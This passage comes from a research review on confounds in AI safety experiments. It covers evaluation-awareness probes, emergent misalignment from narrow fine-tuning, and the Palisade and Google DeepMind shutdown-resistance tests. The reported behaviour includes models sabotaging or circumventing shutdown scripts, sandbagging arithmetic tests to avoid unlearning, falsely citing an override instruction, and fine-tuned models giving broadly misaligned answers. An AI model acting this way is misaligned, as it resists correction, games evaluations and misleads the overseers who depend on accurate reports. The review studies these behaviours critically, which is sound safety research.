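- Among tests, the change is 98.8 − 0 = 98.8 percentage points.
- Among deployment prompts, it is 94.5 − 0 = 94.5 points.
- The average is 96.65 points.

The effect of context is the average change from deployment to test with layout held fixed. The change is 4.3 points (98.8 − 94.5) for the benchmark layout and 0 for the conversational layout, so the average is 2.15. For the paired probe, the same calculation gives effects of 2.85 points for layout and 95.65 points for context.

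Two of the standard probe's four scores, those for benchmark tests and chats, come from its own training data. The layout and context effects always add up to the benchmark-test score minus the chat score, here 98.8 points, so their sum shows only that the probe learned what it was trained on. The split between the two effects depends entirely on the new sets, rewritten chats and conversational tests. The layout effect minus the context effect is 94.5 points, which equals the rewritten-chat score minus the conversational-test score. A probe that had learned only context would have given a figure near −100.

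Either layout or context would have fitted the standard probe's training data perfectly, so the experiment shows that layout was easier for a linear probe to learn. It does not show that the model lacks information about context, and Devbunova does not claim otherwise.

### Problems with the new prompts

The two sets that decide the result are also the least convincing. MuTual is a benchmark, but the opening turn of a dialogue, without the rest of the conversation or a question about it, contains hardly any sign of a test. Most people would probably take it for ordinary conversation, so the standard probe's score of 0 percent may be reasonable. The paired probe's score of 100 percent is then suspicious, because the probe must have used some difference between MuTual and ShareGPT, and the simplest candidate is the source of the text.

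The rewritten chats have a similar problem. Anyone who sees a question with four lettered options can reasonably infer that it is a test, whatever message it was based on. DeepSeek also wrote all of these prompts but none of the benchmark questions, so the paired probe may have detected DeepSeek's style.

Length could also have helped it, because the length matching covered only the two original sets. The conversational tests were shorter than the chats, and the benchmark tests were slightly shorter than the rewritten chats, so shorter prompts were more likely to be tests in both layouts.

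Devbunova evaluated the paired probe on a random fifth of the pooled prompts, but a probe that recognised sources would also have done well on this check. As a harder check, she ran both probes on 920 prompts from two new sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests. Both probes classified every prompt as deployment. This answer is not absurd, since real users also make harmful requests, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the paired probe had learned to recognise tests in general.

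The standard probe also differs from the one Nguyen and colleagues used, which was trained on answers to yes-or-no questions. Nayan and colleagues tried that kind of probe on Devbunova's prompts in ten Gemma models, and the AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.63 to 0.75. A probe that responded only to layout would score 0.5 if all four sets were the same size, so these probes may have responded to something else. This is weak evidence that they responded to context, because the sets were not the same size, the average AUROC across all layers was only 0.46 to 0.60, and the sources still differed.

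Nayan and colleagues use another experiment to argue that the model's internal signal does not depend on format. A probe trained on SAD prompts for a Gemma 2 model kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts, while the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5 to as low as 33.8 percent. But the rewrites only added text around the original prompts, such as a request to answer in a certain data format or a statement that the AI was being tested, so the original layout was still available to the probe.

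### Asking the models directly

Some studies test for evaluation awareness by asking models directly instead of using probes. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test, according to the summary in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, with questions chosen separately for each model. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

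Changing the wording of the question largely reversed how GPT-5.4 classified transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work. It almost never classified them as tests when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but nearly always did when asked about their origin.

Li and colleagues also found a confound in the deployment transcripts. They had six models judge transcripts written by all six, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most deployment-like. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, although it should have accounted for none. Most of this effect came from writing style, and it remained when another model regenerated up to the last nine messages. These results make it more plausible that DeepSeek's style helped the paired probe.

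These studies show that models can often tell tests from deployment when asked, but tests and real conversations usually differ in layout too. Nayan and colleagues asked open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to make this distinction on Needham's chat transcripts and Devbunova's four sets of prompts. The best of 37 models scored 0.714 on the transcripts, while the best score on Devbunova's prompts was 0.622. The model that Devbunova had probed scored 0.644 on the transcripts and 0.491 on Devbunova's prompts, where it answered "test" for nearly every prompt with a benchmark layout.

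This confirms without a probe that layout strongly affects at least some models' answers. But the low scores may exaggerate the models' weakness, because the MuTual prompts also count as tests here. A careful human reader who labeled the rewritten chats as tests and the MuTual lines as ordinary conversation would score about 0.5 if the two sets were the same size.

Larger models may rely less on formatting. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters gave formatting or artificial-looking details as their main reason in 90 to 96 percent of cases, compared with 60 to 66 percent for models with 12 to 14 billion. The larger models more often recognised a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt. The request for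 "structural or semantic evidence" probably encouraged all the models to mention structure, but it does not explain the difference between sizes. A bigger worry is that the reasons a model states may not be the ones behind its classification.

### What the probes measure and what the models know

None of these studies tested a probe with both layout and source held constant, so a high AUROC is not yet good evidence that a probe detects evaluation awareness. There is better evidence that frontier models themselves can tell the available tests from the available conversations, and they are improving at it. We do not know how well they would do if the tests and conversations had the same layout, because the experiments that varied layout and context independently used only smaller open-weight models. Whether a model relies on layout may not matter much to someone running a safety test today,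 since a model that recognises a test from its layout could still change its behaviour. It matters more for fixing the test, because rewriting it as a casual message would help only if the model was recognising it by its layout.

It is also unclear whether models use the directions that the probes find. Heidari and colleagues trained probes on pairs of short prompts that announced either a real user or an AI evaluator. The probes' scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested, and in four of six models a random direction did better. The models rarely mentioned being tested, which left little to predict. But adding the probes' directions to the activations made some models mention tests more often.

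Nguyen and colleagues tried a similar intervention on sandbagging. When they told Llama that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, its accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5 percent of the lost accuracy. Telling the model in the prompt that it was now deployed and didn't need to worry about being shut down recovered 83 percent.

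## Training-data format and the shared direction for emergent misalignment

When researchers compare models trained on data with the same prompt layout, similarities between the models may come from the layout. This effect probably inflated a claim about emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original emergent misalignment experiment, first reported in 2025, and adds new ones. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o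 gave none. Some of these answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AIs should enslave humans.

To narrow down the cause, Betley and colleagues trained two control models. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Neither model became broadly misaligned, so they suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

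Other researchers got the same effect from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40 percent.

### One direction for several datasets

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) argued that models misaligned by different datasets represent misalignment along nearly the same direction in activation space. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, give a clear version of the method for finding such a direction:

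1. Run aligned and misaligned answers to the same questions through the fine-tuned model.
2. At one layer, average the activations over all the tokens of each answer.
3. Subtract the mean for the aligned answers from the mean for the misaligned ones.
4. Divide the result by its length to get a vector u of length 1.

To ablate the direction, researchers remove the part of each activation vector h that lies along u:

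h′ = h − (h · u)u

Suppose h is (3, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8). Then h · u is 2.6, and h′ is (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08), which is perpendicular to u. If the model's harmful answers depend on this direction, removing the component along u should make them rarer.

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0, but most of the similarities Soligo and colleagues found were above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a later paper by the same team, repeats the claim and recommends using the shared representation to monitor and correct models. If this worked in general, a developer could detect misalignment without knowing which data had caused it.

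However, u contains every average difference between the two groups of answers. Haseeb and Tahir point out that these may include differences of content or style. Two models could therefore have similar directions because their harmful answers have a similar style.

### Rewriting advice as code

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, noticed that the medical, financial and sports datasets have the same format, in which a user asks for advice and the assistant answers in a few sentences, while the insecure-code dataset does not. To test whether the format mattered, they rewrote three datasets in a different one and tried to keep the content the same.

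In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine and dietary supplements affect their eligibility to donate blood, and the assistant wrongly says they are immediately disqualifying. The rewritten version presents this as a programming task with fields such as "started_new_exercise_routine". Li and colleagues also turned a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, into short Python functions. They rewrote the insecure code as advice about programming.

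Misalignment fell in every model and dataset Li and colleagues tested, by 52.5 percent on average. It is unclear whether this includes insecure code rewritten as advice. In their introduction, they write that the advice format causes more misalignment than the code format. But in the caption to their results, they describe drops when advice became code "and vice versa". If the caption is right, rewriting insecure code as advice also reduced misalignment, even though it made the data more like the test questions. The rewriting itself might then have weakened the datasets' effect, whatever the format.

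The comparison of directions is more informative. For Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues compared the direction from the medical-advice model with three others:

| Other model's training data | Content | Format | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | Different | Same | 0.80 |
| Medical advice as code | Same | Different | 0.46 |
| Aesthetic preferences as code | Different | Different | −0.12 |

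In a second model, Olmo-3.1-32B, the similarity was 0.77 between medical and financial advice, −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code, and 0.18 between financial advice and insecure code.

These numbers show that not every dataset leads to the same direction. When only the format changed, the similarity was 0.46, far above chance. The values near zero come from pairs that differ in content as well as format, so they don't show that format alone makes the similarity vanish.

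The three Qwen values form most of a factorial design. Changing only the content lowers the similarity from a perfect 1 to 0.80, and changing only the format lowers it to 0.46. If the two effects added up, changing both would lower it to 0.26. The actual figure was −0.12, so there is no sign of a component that all the models share. Li and colleagues do not report the similarity between the two code-format models. A high value would suggest that each format has its own shared direction, while a low one would suggest that models trained on code have little in common.

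They also tried ablation on the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing the model's own direction reduced the rate to 1.30 percent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28 percent.

The increase is surprising because the two directions are almost perpendicular, so removing one should leave the other nearly intact and have little effect on misalignment. The insecure-code direction may carry something that restrains harmful answers in the medical model, or removing it may have disrupted the model in some other way. Ablating a random direction would have helped distinguish these explanations. Ablating the financial-advice direction would have shown whether ablation transfers between datasets with the same format. Even without these tests, the result is a clear reason not to use a direction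 from one dataset to repair a model trained on another.

### Other differences between the datasets

The rewritten data changed the format and also added justifications for the flawed choices. In the original insecure-code dataset, the assistant supplies flawed code without comment. In Li and colleagues' example of the advice version, it recommends a flawed check of web addresses and dismisses the proper fix as "unnecessary fussiness". Betley and colleagues suspected that apparent intent causes the effect, so adding a justification could matter a good deal.

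Rewriting also changes the task the user gives the model. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of task and topic. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation), fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from each of the 12 combinations, and tested it on all of them. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. The three advice datasets vary only the topic, so they were a fairly easy test of whether misalignment has one general form. Asking for a function instead of medical advice changes both the task and the layout, so Li and colleagues' experiment cannot separate their effects.

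Measurement error may also have lowered some of the similarities. Rewriting reduced misalignment, so there were fewer harmful answers for estimating a direction. This makes the estimates noisier, and random errors pull their cosine similarity towards zero. Models trained on insecure code also sometimes answer ordinary questions with code. If their harmful and harmless answers contain different amounts of code, the extracted direction may partly represent code.

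*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) applies the extraction method to a related problem, in which training on harmless data leads to misaligned behaviour, and finds nearly perpendicular directions for different datasets. Since the method doesn't automatically produce similar directions, something about the advice datasets needs to account for the high similarity of theirs. Their shared style could be enough.

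Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared mechanisms as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one such head would be less than one in a thousand.

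The rankings were probably not independent, however, because all three directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. A better test was to replace the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model while it generated new answers:

| Training data | Misaligned, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
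| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The chosen heads clearly contribute to misalignment, although the test used only nine questions. Like the original claim, this experiment is limited because all the training data were advice. It shows that models trained on similar requests partly share a mechanism, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on insecure code would share it too.

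### The format of the test questions

The format of the evaluation questions also affects how much misalignment researchers find. Betley and colleagues showed this with their "evil numbers" dataset. They told a language model to be evil and misaligned and had it continue number sequences. Its continuations included many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then removed the instruction from the data and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences.

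They tested the resulting models with three versions of the same eight questions (the wording is in Betley and colleagues' supplement). The first version left the questions unchanged. The second added a request for three to seven words in a comma-separated list. The third also put a short list of random numbers before the question, which made it look much like the training data. The more closely the questions resembled the training data, the more often the models gave misaligned answers.

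Demanding very short answers is unlikely to cause misaligned-looking replies by itself, for example by leaving no room for a caveat. Models trained on numbers from an ordinary assistant showed almost no misalignment on any version, and GPT-4o without fine-tuning showed none. The format had an effect only in combination with the harmful training data.

The insecure-code models behaved similarly. Adding "Answer with a JSON" to the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) significantly increased misalignment in GPT-4o. JSON is a standard format for structured data. Asking for the answer as a Python string also significantly increased misalignment in GPT-4o, and it raised the rate in every other model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected when they answered in ordinary prose.

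Li and colleagues offer a more general account, based on how close a prompt is to the training data. They measured the distance from each of 822 user prompts to the average training prompt in the original model's activation space, then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Closer prompts elicited more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because they averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best layer. They also found that open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, tended to lie closer to the three advice datasets. This may explain part of the correlation for those datasets, but not for insecure code.

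*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This makes it more plausible that emergent misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts rather than switching on everywhere at once.

### Behaviour tied to the training prompt

If misalignment depends on how closely a test resembles the training data, an intervention can appear to prevent it just by making the two less alike. Suppose researchers fine-tune two models on the same harmful data, one with no system prompt and the other with a fixed one, then test both without a system prompt. If the second model behaves better, the prompt may have stopped it from becoming broadly misaligned, or the model may have learned to misbehave mainly when the prompt is present, which this test would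 not detect.

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) call the second possibility *conditionalization*. It is a confound because changing the training prompt also changes how training differs from testing.

Their main example is *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training data and removes the instruction after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They argue that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

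They applied the same idea to emergent misalignment by training models on insecure code and two other datasets with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they tested these models without the prompt, the models were much less misaligned than those trained without it, but they still wrote insecure code.

Tan and colleagues ran two controls, one with a meaningless string as the training prompt and the other with a placebo that closely resembled a successful inoculation prompt but did not mention errors in the code. Both prompts made training differ from testing, so conditionalization alone should have reduced misalignment, but neither did.

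Riché and Warncke, who also worked on the original study, repeated and extended seven experiments from it and another paper, mostly with smaller models. This time some irrelevant prompts did suppress the trained behaviour. In the insecure-code experiment, one such prompt significantly reduced misalignment. Even training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another gave less misalignment than using the same prompt for both.

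Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, so that the model could not tie its behaviour to one exact text. In the insecure-code experiment, the reworded prompts no longer reduced misalignment. Rewording may also weaken a real inoculation effect, and each result came from a single training run, so this is not conclusive evidence against inoculation. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts did not suppress either behaviour. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization explains part of the benefit in at least some cases, but they cannot tell how much.

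Some of the benefit is probably real. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut misalignment in three models from about 7 percent to 0.2–0.3 percent. Inoculation prompts worked better than placebos, and part of the protection remained when the prompt was also used in testing. Conditionalization cannot easily explain the remaining protection, because training and testing then used the same prompt.

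### Misalignment that standard tests miss

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden misalignment by making test prompts resemble the training data. They trained GPT-4o on various mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat data. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time in the standard test. When the system prompt asked for a Python string, the rate was 25.0 percent, and it was still 22.3 percent when only 20 percent of the mixture was insecure code.

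The inoculated models had a similar problem. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt also gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". These prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* offers a partial explanation for why a request for honesty could trigger misalignment. A prompt is more likely to bring back the behaviour if it produces activations similar to those from the inoculation prompt, and similar wording only partly predicts similar activations.

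Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined the control in which users ask for insecure code for educational purposes. GPT-4.1 trained on that data showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions, as in the original study. When the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1 percent, while a model trained on secure code stayed near zero. So the educational requests had hidden some of the misalignment in GPT-4.1. In GPT-4o, the model used in the original experiment, the rate was only 0.3 percent, and the control still mostly supports the explanation based on intent.

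The length of the training answers can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to cure its misalignment, and further risky training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid cure disappeared, and training on risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

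### What survives

Emergent misalignment itself is well established. Separate teams have produced it by training models from several companies on code, several kinds of advice, and unpopular aesthetic preferences. Controls trained on harmless data usually show little or none, so the format of the questions cannot fully explain it.

The size of the effect varies widely, however. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tests 12 open models trained on insecure code, 11 of them with two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Betley and colleagues also report a stronger effect in larger models.

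Model size does not reliably predict emergent misalignment either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models across several datasets and finds almost no effect in Qwen3.8-27B, whose misalignment rate went from 13.5 to 13.7 percent even though the fine-tuning had apparently worked. The study tested for eight kinds of behaviour, so a narrow choice of questions is less likely to explain the result than it would be in a test with a single score. But given the results with Python strings, a low rate on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a model is not misaligned.

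A narrower claim about the shared direction still holds. Models that start from the same base and learn from similar kinds of bad advice develop similar directions, and probably share some of the mechanism behind them. A monitor built from those directions might work well on another model trained on bad advice, but there is little reason to expect it to work on one trained on insecure code.

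## Instruction wording and resistance to shutdown

In tests of whether models resist shutdown, rewording the instructions has made the resistance disappear, at least in some models. By contrast, asking for a Python string can bring out misalignment that ordinary questions miss.

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known of these tests in 2025. It placed language models in a simulated computer and gave them a set of simple maths problems, which they fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the models received a message that requesting the next problem would shut the machine down, so a model that carried on as instructed could not finish the set. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs.

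Palisade also tried telling the models to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models still sometimes disabled the script, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

Palisade observed models removing an obstacle to their task, which does not establish self-preservation. The shutdown would have both stopped the model and left the problems unfinished, so a model that only tried to finish would behave just like one that tried to survive. Palisade's researchers favour the task-completion explanation and put it in the title of their paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026).

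### Which instruction comes first

A model told to solve the problems and also to allow a shutdown cannot always do both. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the company's interpretability team tested whether models resisted because they did not know which instruction took priority. The team built a close copy of Palisade's test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions:

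| Instructions to the model | Shutdown notice arrives | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problems | Before the task is done | 7% |
| Also comply with any shutdown notice | Before the task is done | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else | Before the task is done | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | Before the task is done | 100% |
| Original instructions | After the answers are in | 100% |

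The team then tried the two clearest sets of instructions on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, with 500 samples each. Neither model ever tried to avoid shutdown. Both also complied every time the notice came after the task.

The team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Gemini's 7 percent compliance rate therefore does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 percent of episodes. It often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the shutdown script, which are reasonable things to do before a computer turns off. Some failures in the 84 percent condition were more serious, because Gemini tried to rename files or remove the script's permission to run.

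The perfect scores are more impressive because, under the strict definition, even a harmless detour would have counted as a failure. They still don't prove that resistance never happens. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with none in 500.

The clearest instructions made two changes at once, stating that shutdown took precedence and telling the model to keep requesting problems after the notice. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes took no action, apparently because it treated stopping as the way to comply, and this counted as a failure under the strict definition. Part of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may therefore come from explaining how to comply rather than from clarifying which instruction mattered more.

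### Part of the puzzle

Gemini writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the team read these traces. When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or at least saving its progress, and often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. A second copy of Gemini classified the traces and found this possibility in 33 percent of non-compliant episodes without the warning and 89 percent of those with it. People checked a sample of its classifications.

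The rise from 33 to 89 percent is misleading by itself, because the warning left far fewer failures to classify. Failures that mentioned a puzzle fell from about 310 episodes to 140, while other failures fell from about 620 to fewer than 20. In most of the remaining failures, Gemini suspected a trick. The team did not report how often Gemini had the same suspicion in compliant episodes, so the traces do not show whether the suspicion made it less likely to comply.

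A commenter on the post objected that the warning was not very ambiguous, since someone told to take a maths quiz but to hand over their pen if asked wouldn't hide the pen. A member of the team replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, a player may well assume that the real puzzle is to get around this rule.

That is a plausible account of Gemini, but it may not apply to other models. When Palisade used more difficult maths problems, which should look less like a pretext for some other puzzle, resistance barely changed. OpenAI also does not show users o3's full reasoning, so outsiders have to infer why it resists mainly from its behaviour. When Palisade asked OpenAI's models for an explanation, the answer was often that they had disabled the script to complete the task. Some answers instead falsely cited an instruction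 to override the shutdown.

### Threats to the model itself

If Gemini had a strong survival drive, wiping and replacing it should have triggered that drive. But clear instructions had already brought compliance to 100 percent, and a weak preference for survival would show up only if it could outweigh those instructions. The test is therefore good evidence against a strong drive but provides little evidence about a weak one.

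Palisade made a similar threat without first specifying which instruction took priority. It told models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. The two experiments suggest that a threat to the model affects resistance when the instructions don't set a clear priority, although they used different wordings and measures of resistance. Palisade also warned that its threat was particularly unrealistic, so models may have treated it as fiction and played along.

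Palisade tested self-preservation more directly in another experiment by changing "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down". Resistance fell in o3 but not in the other models, so the reference to the model itself apparently did not drive their behaviour. A cleaner test would threaten only the task, for example by announcing that the next command would delete the remaining problems. If models sabotaged that command as often as they sabotaged shutdown, self-preservation would explain little of their resistance.

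### Palisade's clearer prompts

Palisade rewrote its prompts in response to the objection that its instructions conflicted. It now told models to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and in the strongest version added that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance generally fell but did not always stop. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47 percent of tests with one of the weaker versions.

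Google DeepMind's team then tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than the team's own prompts. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication by a course participant, tested prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's in Palisade's environment. There, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none with the prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's. Palisade's own larger sample had shown resistance in 23.4 percent of runs with its prompt.

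This small replication kept Palisade's environment and definition of resistance, so neither the stricter scoring nor a quirk in Google DeepMind's copy of the test explains why resistance disappeared in o4-mini. But the replication replaced the system prompt, the user prompt and the framing of the questions together, so it cannot show which change was needed.

The full study by Schlatter and colleagues covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Thorstad (2026) summarises some of its results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. Including the instruction in the user's message reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of trials when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if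 it interrupted the task, and in 2 percent with the strongest wording.

So models vary widely in how much clarification they need. If Grok 4 resisted only because it could not tell which instruction took priority, the second wording should have helped more than it did, since it addressed that conflict. Perhaps Grok 4 gives unusual weight to finishing tasks and yields only to very forceful language. Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared, but it did not test Grok 4, the model that was hardest to stop.

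Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt. OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt priority over a user's requests, so putting the instruction there should have strengthened it. The highest rate of interference despite an explicit instruction was 97 percent. That figure presumably comes from a test with the instruction in the system prompt, because Grok 4's rate with the instruction in the user's message was only 72 percent. Palisade had no explanation for the effect of placement, and ambiguity about priority doesn't obviously explain it either.

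In February 2026, Palisade Research also demonstrated shutdown resistance outside its maths test, on a physical robot controlled by a language model. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

### Unclear intent in a sandbagging test

Ambiguous instructions can also make a model appear to be preserving itself in tests that don't mention shutdown. Gerson and Aditya studied a sandbagging test in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. The model takes an arithmetic test and reads a file stating that any model scoring above 50 percent will not be deployed and will undergo "unlearning", which removes abilities. DeepSeek's R1 model can score close to 100 percent, but it scored 50 percent or less in 60.5 percent of runs.

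R1's reasoning suggested that it scored low because it misunderstood the developers' intent. The prompt included a statement that the developers wanted to determine whether the model could be deployed. R1's reasoning often quoted this, combined it with the rule about high scores, and concluded that the developers wanted a low score. Changes meant to clarify their intent reduced the rate of low scores to 4.2 percent in R1, and from 31.6 percent to zero in o3.

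Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion entirely explained the sandbagging, which is probably too strong, because their changes also made the consequences of a high score less prominent. They removed the sentence about deployment, made the file longer and moved the rule about high scores to a list of past edits at the bottom, with a note that the rule still applied but that developers had taken it out of the main text so that models would not see it during tests. A model with a strong preference for deployment would still have had a reason to score low, so the result counts against such a preference. A weaker preference might have affected scores only when the rule was hard to miss. The researchers were also less confident about o3, because they could not read its full reasoning.

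### A confound or the behaviour people feared?

Everyone in this dispute largely agrees that models resisted shutdown because they were trying to finish the task, but not on whether that should be reassuring.

One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the team had missed the point. The old worry about shutdown rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal, so it does not assume that AI systems fear death. On this view, a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its sums is following the same logic, and if a clear instruction stops it, that shows only that the model currently gives the instruction more weight. The commenter added that developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance, and expected such reasoning to become stronger as companies trained models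 on longer tasks.

One of the investigators replied by separating two kinds of instrumental reasoning. In the narrow kind, the model prevents a shutdown because it would stop the model from completing a task the user set. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The investigator did not rule out the general kind, but thought the narrow kind and ordinary instruction-following were enough to explain the results, so the experiment provided little evidence for anything more.

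The commenter did not accept that the distinction mattered much. A model with no lasting wish to survive might still conclude, in each new session, that staying on would help with its task, and the risk would be about the same.

The disagreement was then about how well people can control a model's goals with ordinary language. Narrow instrumental reasoning is a manageable problem if a developer can reliably instruct a model that allowing shutdown outranks every task, but not if each new situation needs its own carefully tested sentence. Another commenter predicted that a general instruction, such as one saying that the model's real goal was to obey the user's intent, would not stop the resistance. The person who replied conceded this but attributed it to the strange setting, in which a model cannot easily work out what the user intends.

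Palisade's experiment is good evidence that a model will sometimes disable a shutdown mechanism that stands in the way of its task, but poor evidence that models value their own survival. The unfinished task is a confound for the claim about survival, because it produces the same behaviour in a model that doesn't value survival. For the claim about disabling the mechanism, the task is the hypothesised cause. Google DeepMind's control supports this claim, since compliance rose to 100 percent when the shutdown no longer interfered with the task.

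One reader of Palisade's results proposed a more specific explanation for the drive to finish. Companies train reasoning models on tasks that a program can grade automatically, and the models may behave as if a program were always grading them. The reader rewrote the prompt so that, after a shutdown notice, the model earned points for the shutdown and none for the maths. o3 and o4-mini then resisted in 0 of 100 runs, and codex-mini in 1. When the reader added a warning that the model would never run again, the models resisted in at most 2 of 100 runs. The reader had adjusted the prompt using o4-mini and codex-mini, so o3 is the fairest test. These results fit the grading explanation, but the new prompt also made the order of priority very clear, which could also explain them.

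Thorstad argues that the shutdown experiments imply little about existential risk. He points out that the maths test put nobody's life or property at stake and involved only one kind of task. He also argues that most of the problem lay with one model, Grok 4, and that the other twelve might count as evidence against widespread resistance. The first two points seem right. The third relies on the results with instructions in the user's message, and Thorstad underrates how much worse models did with the same instructions in the system prompt, where many developers would put them.

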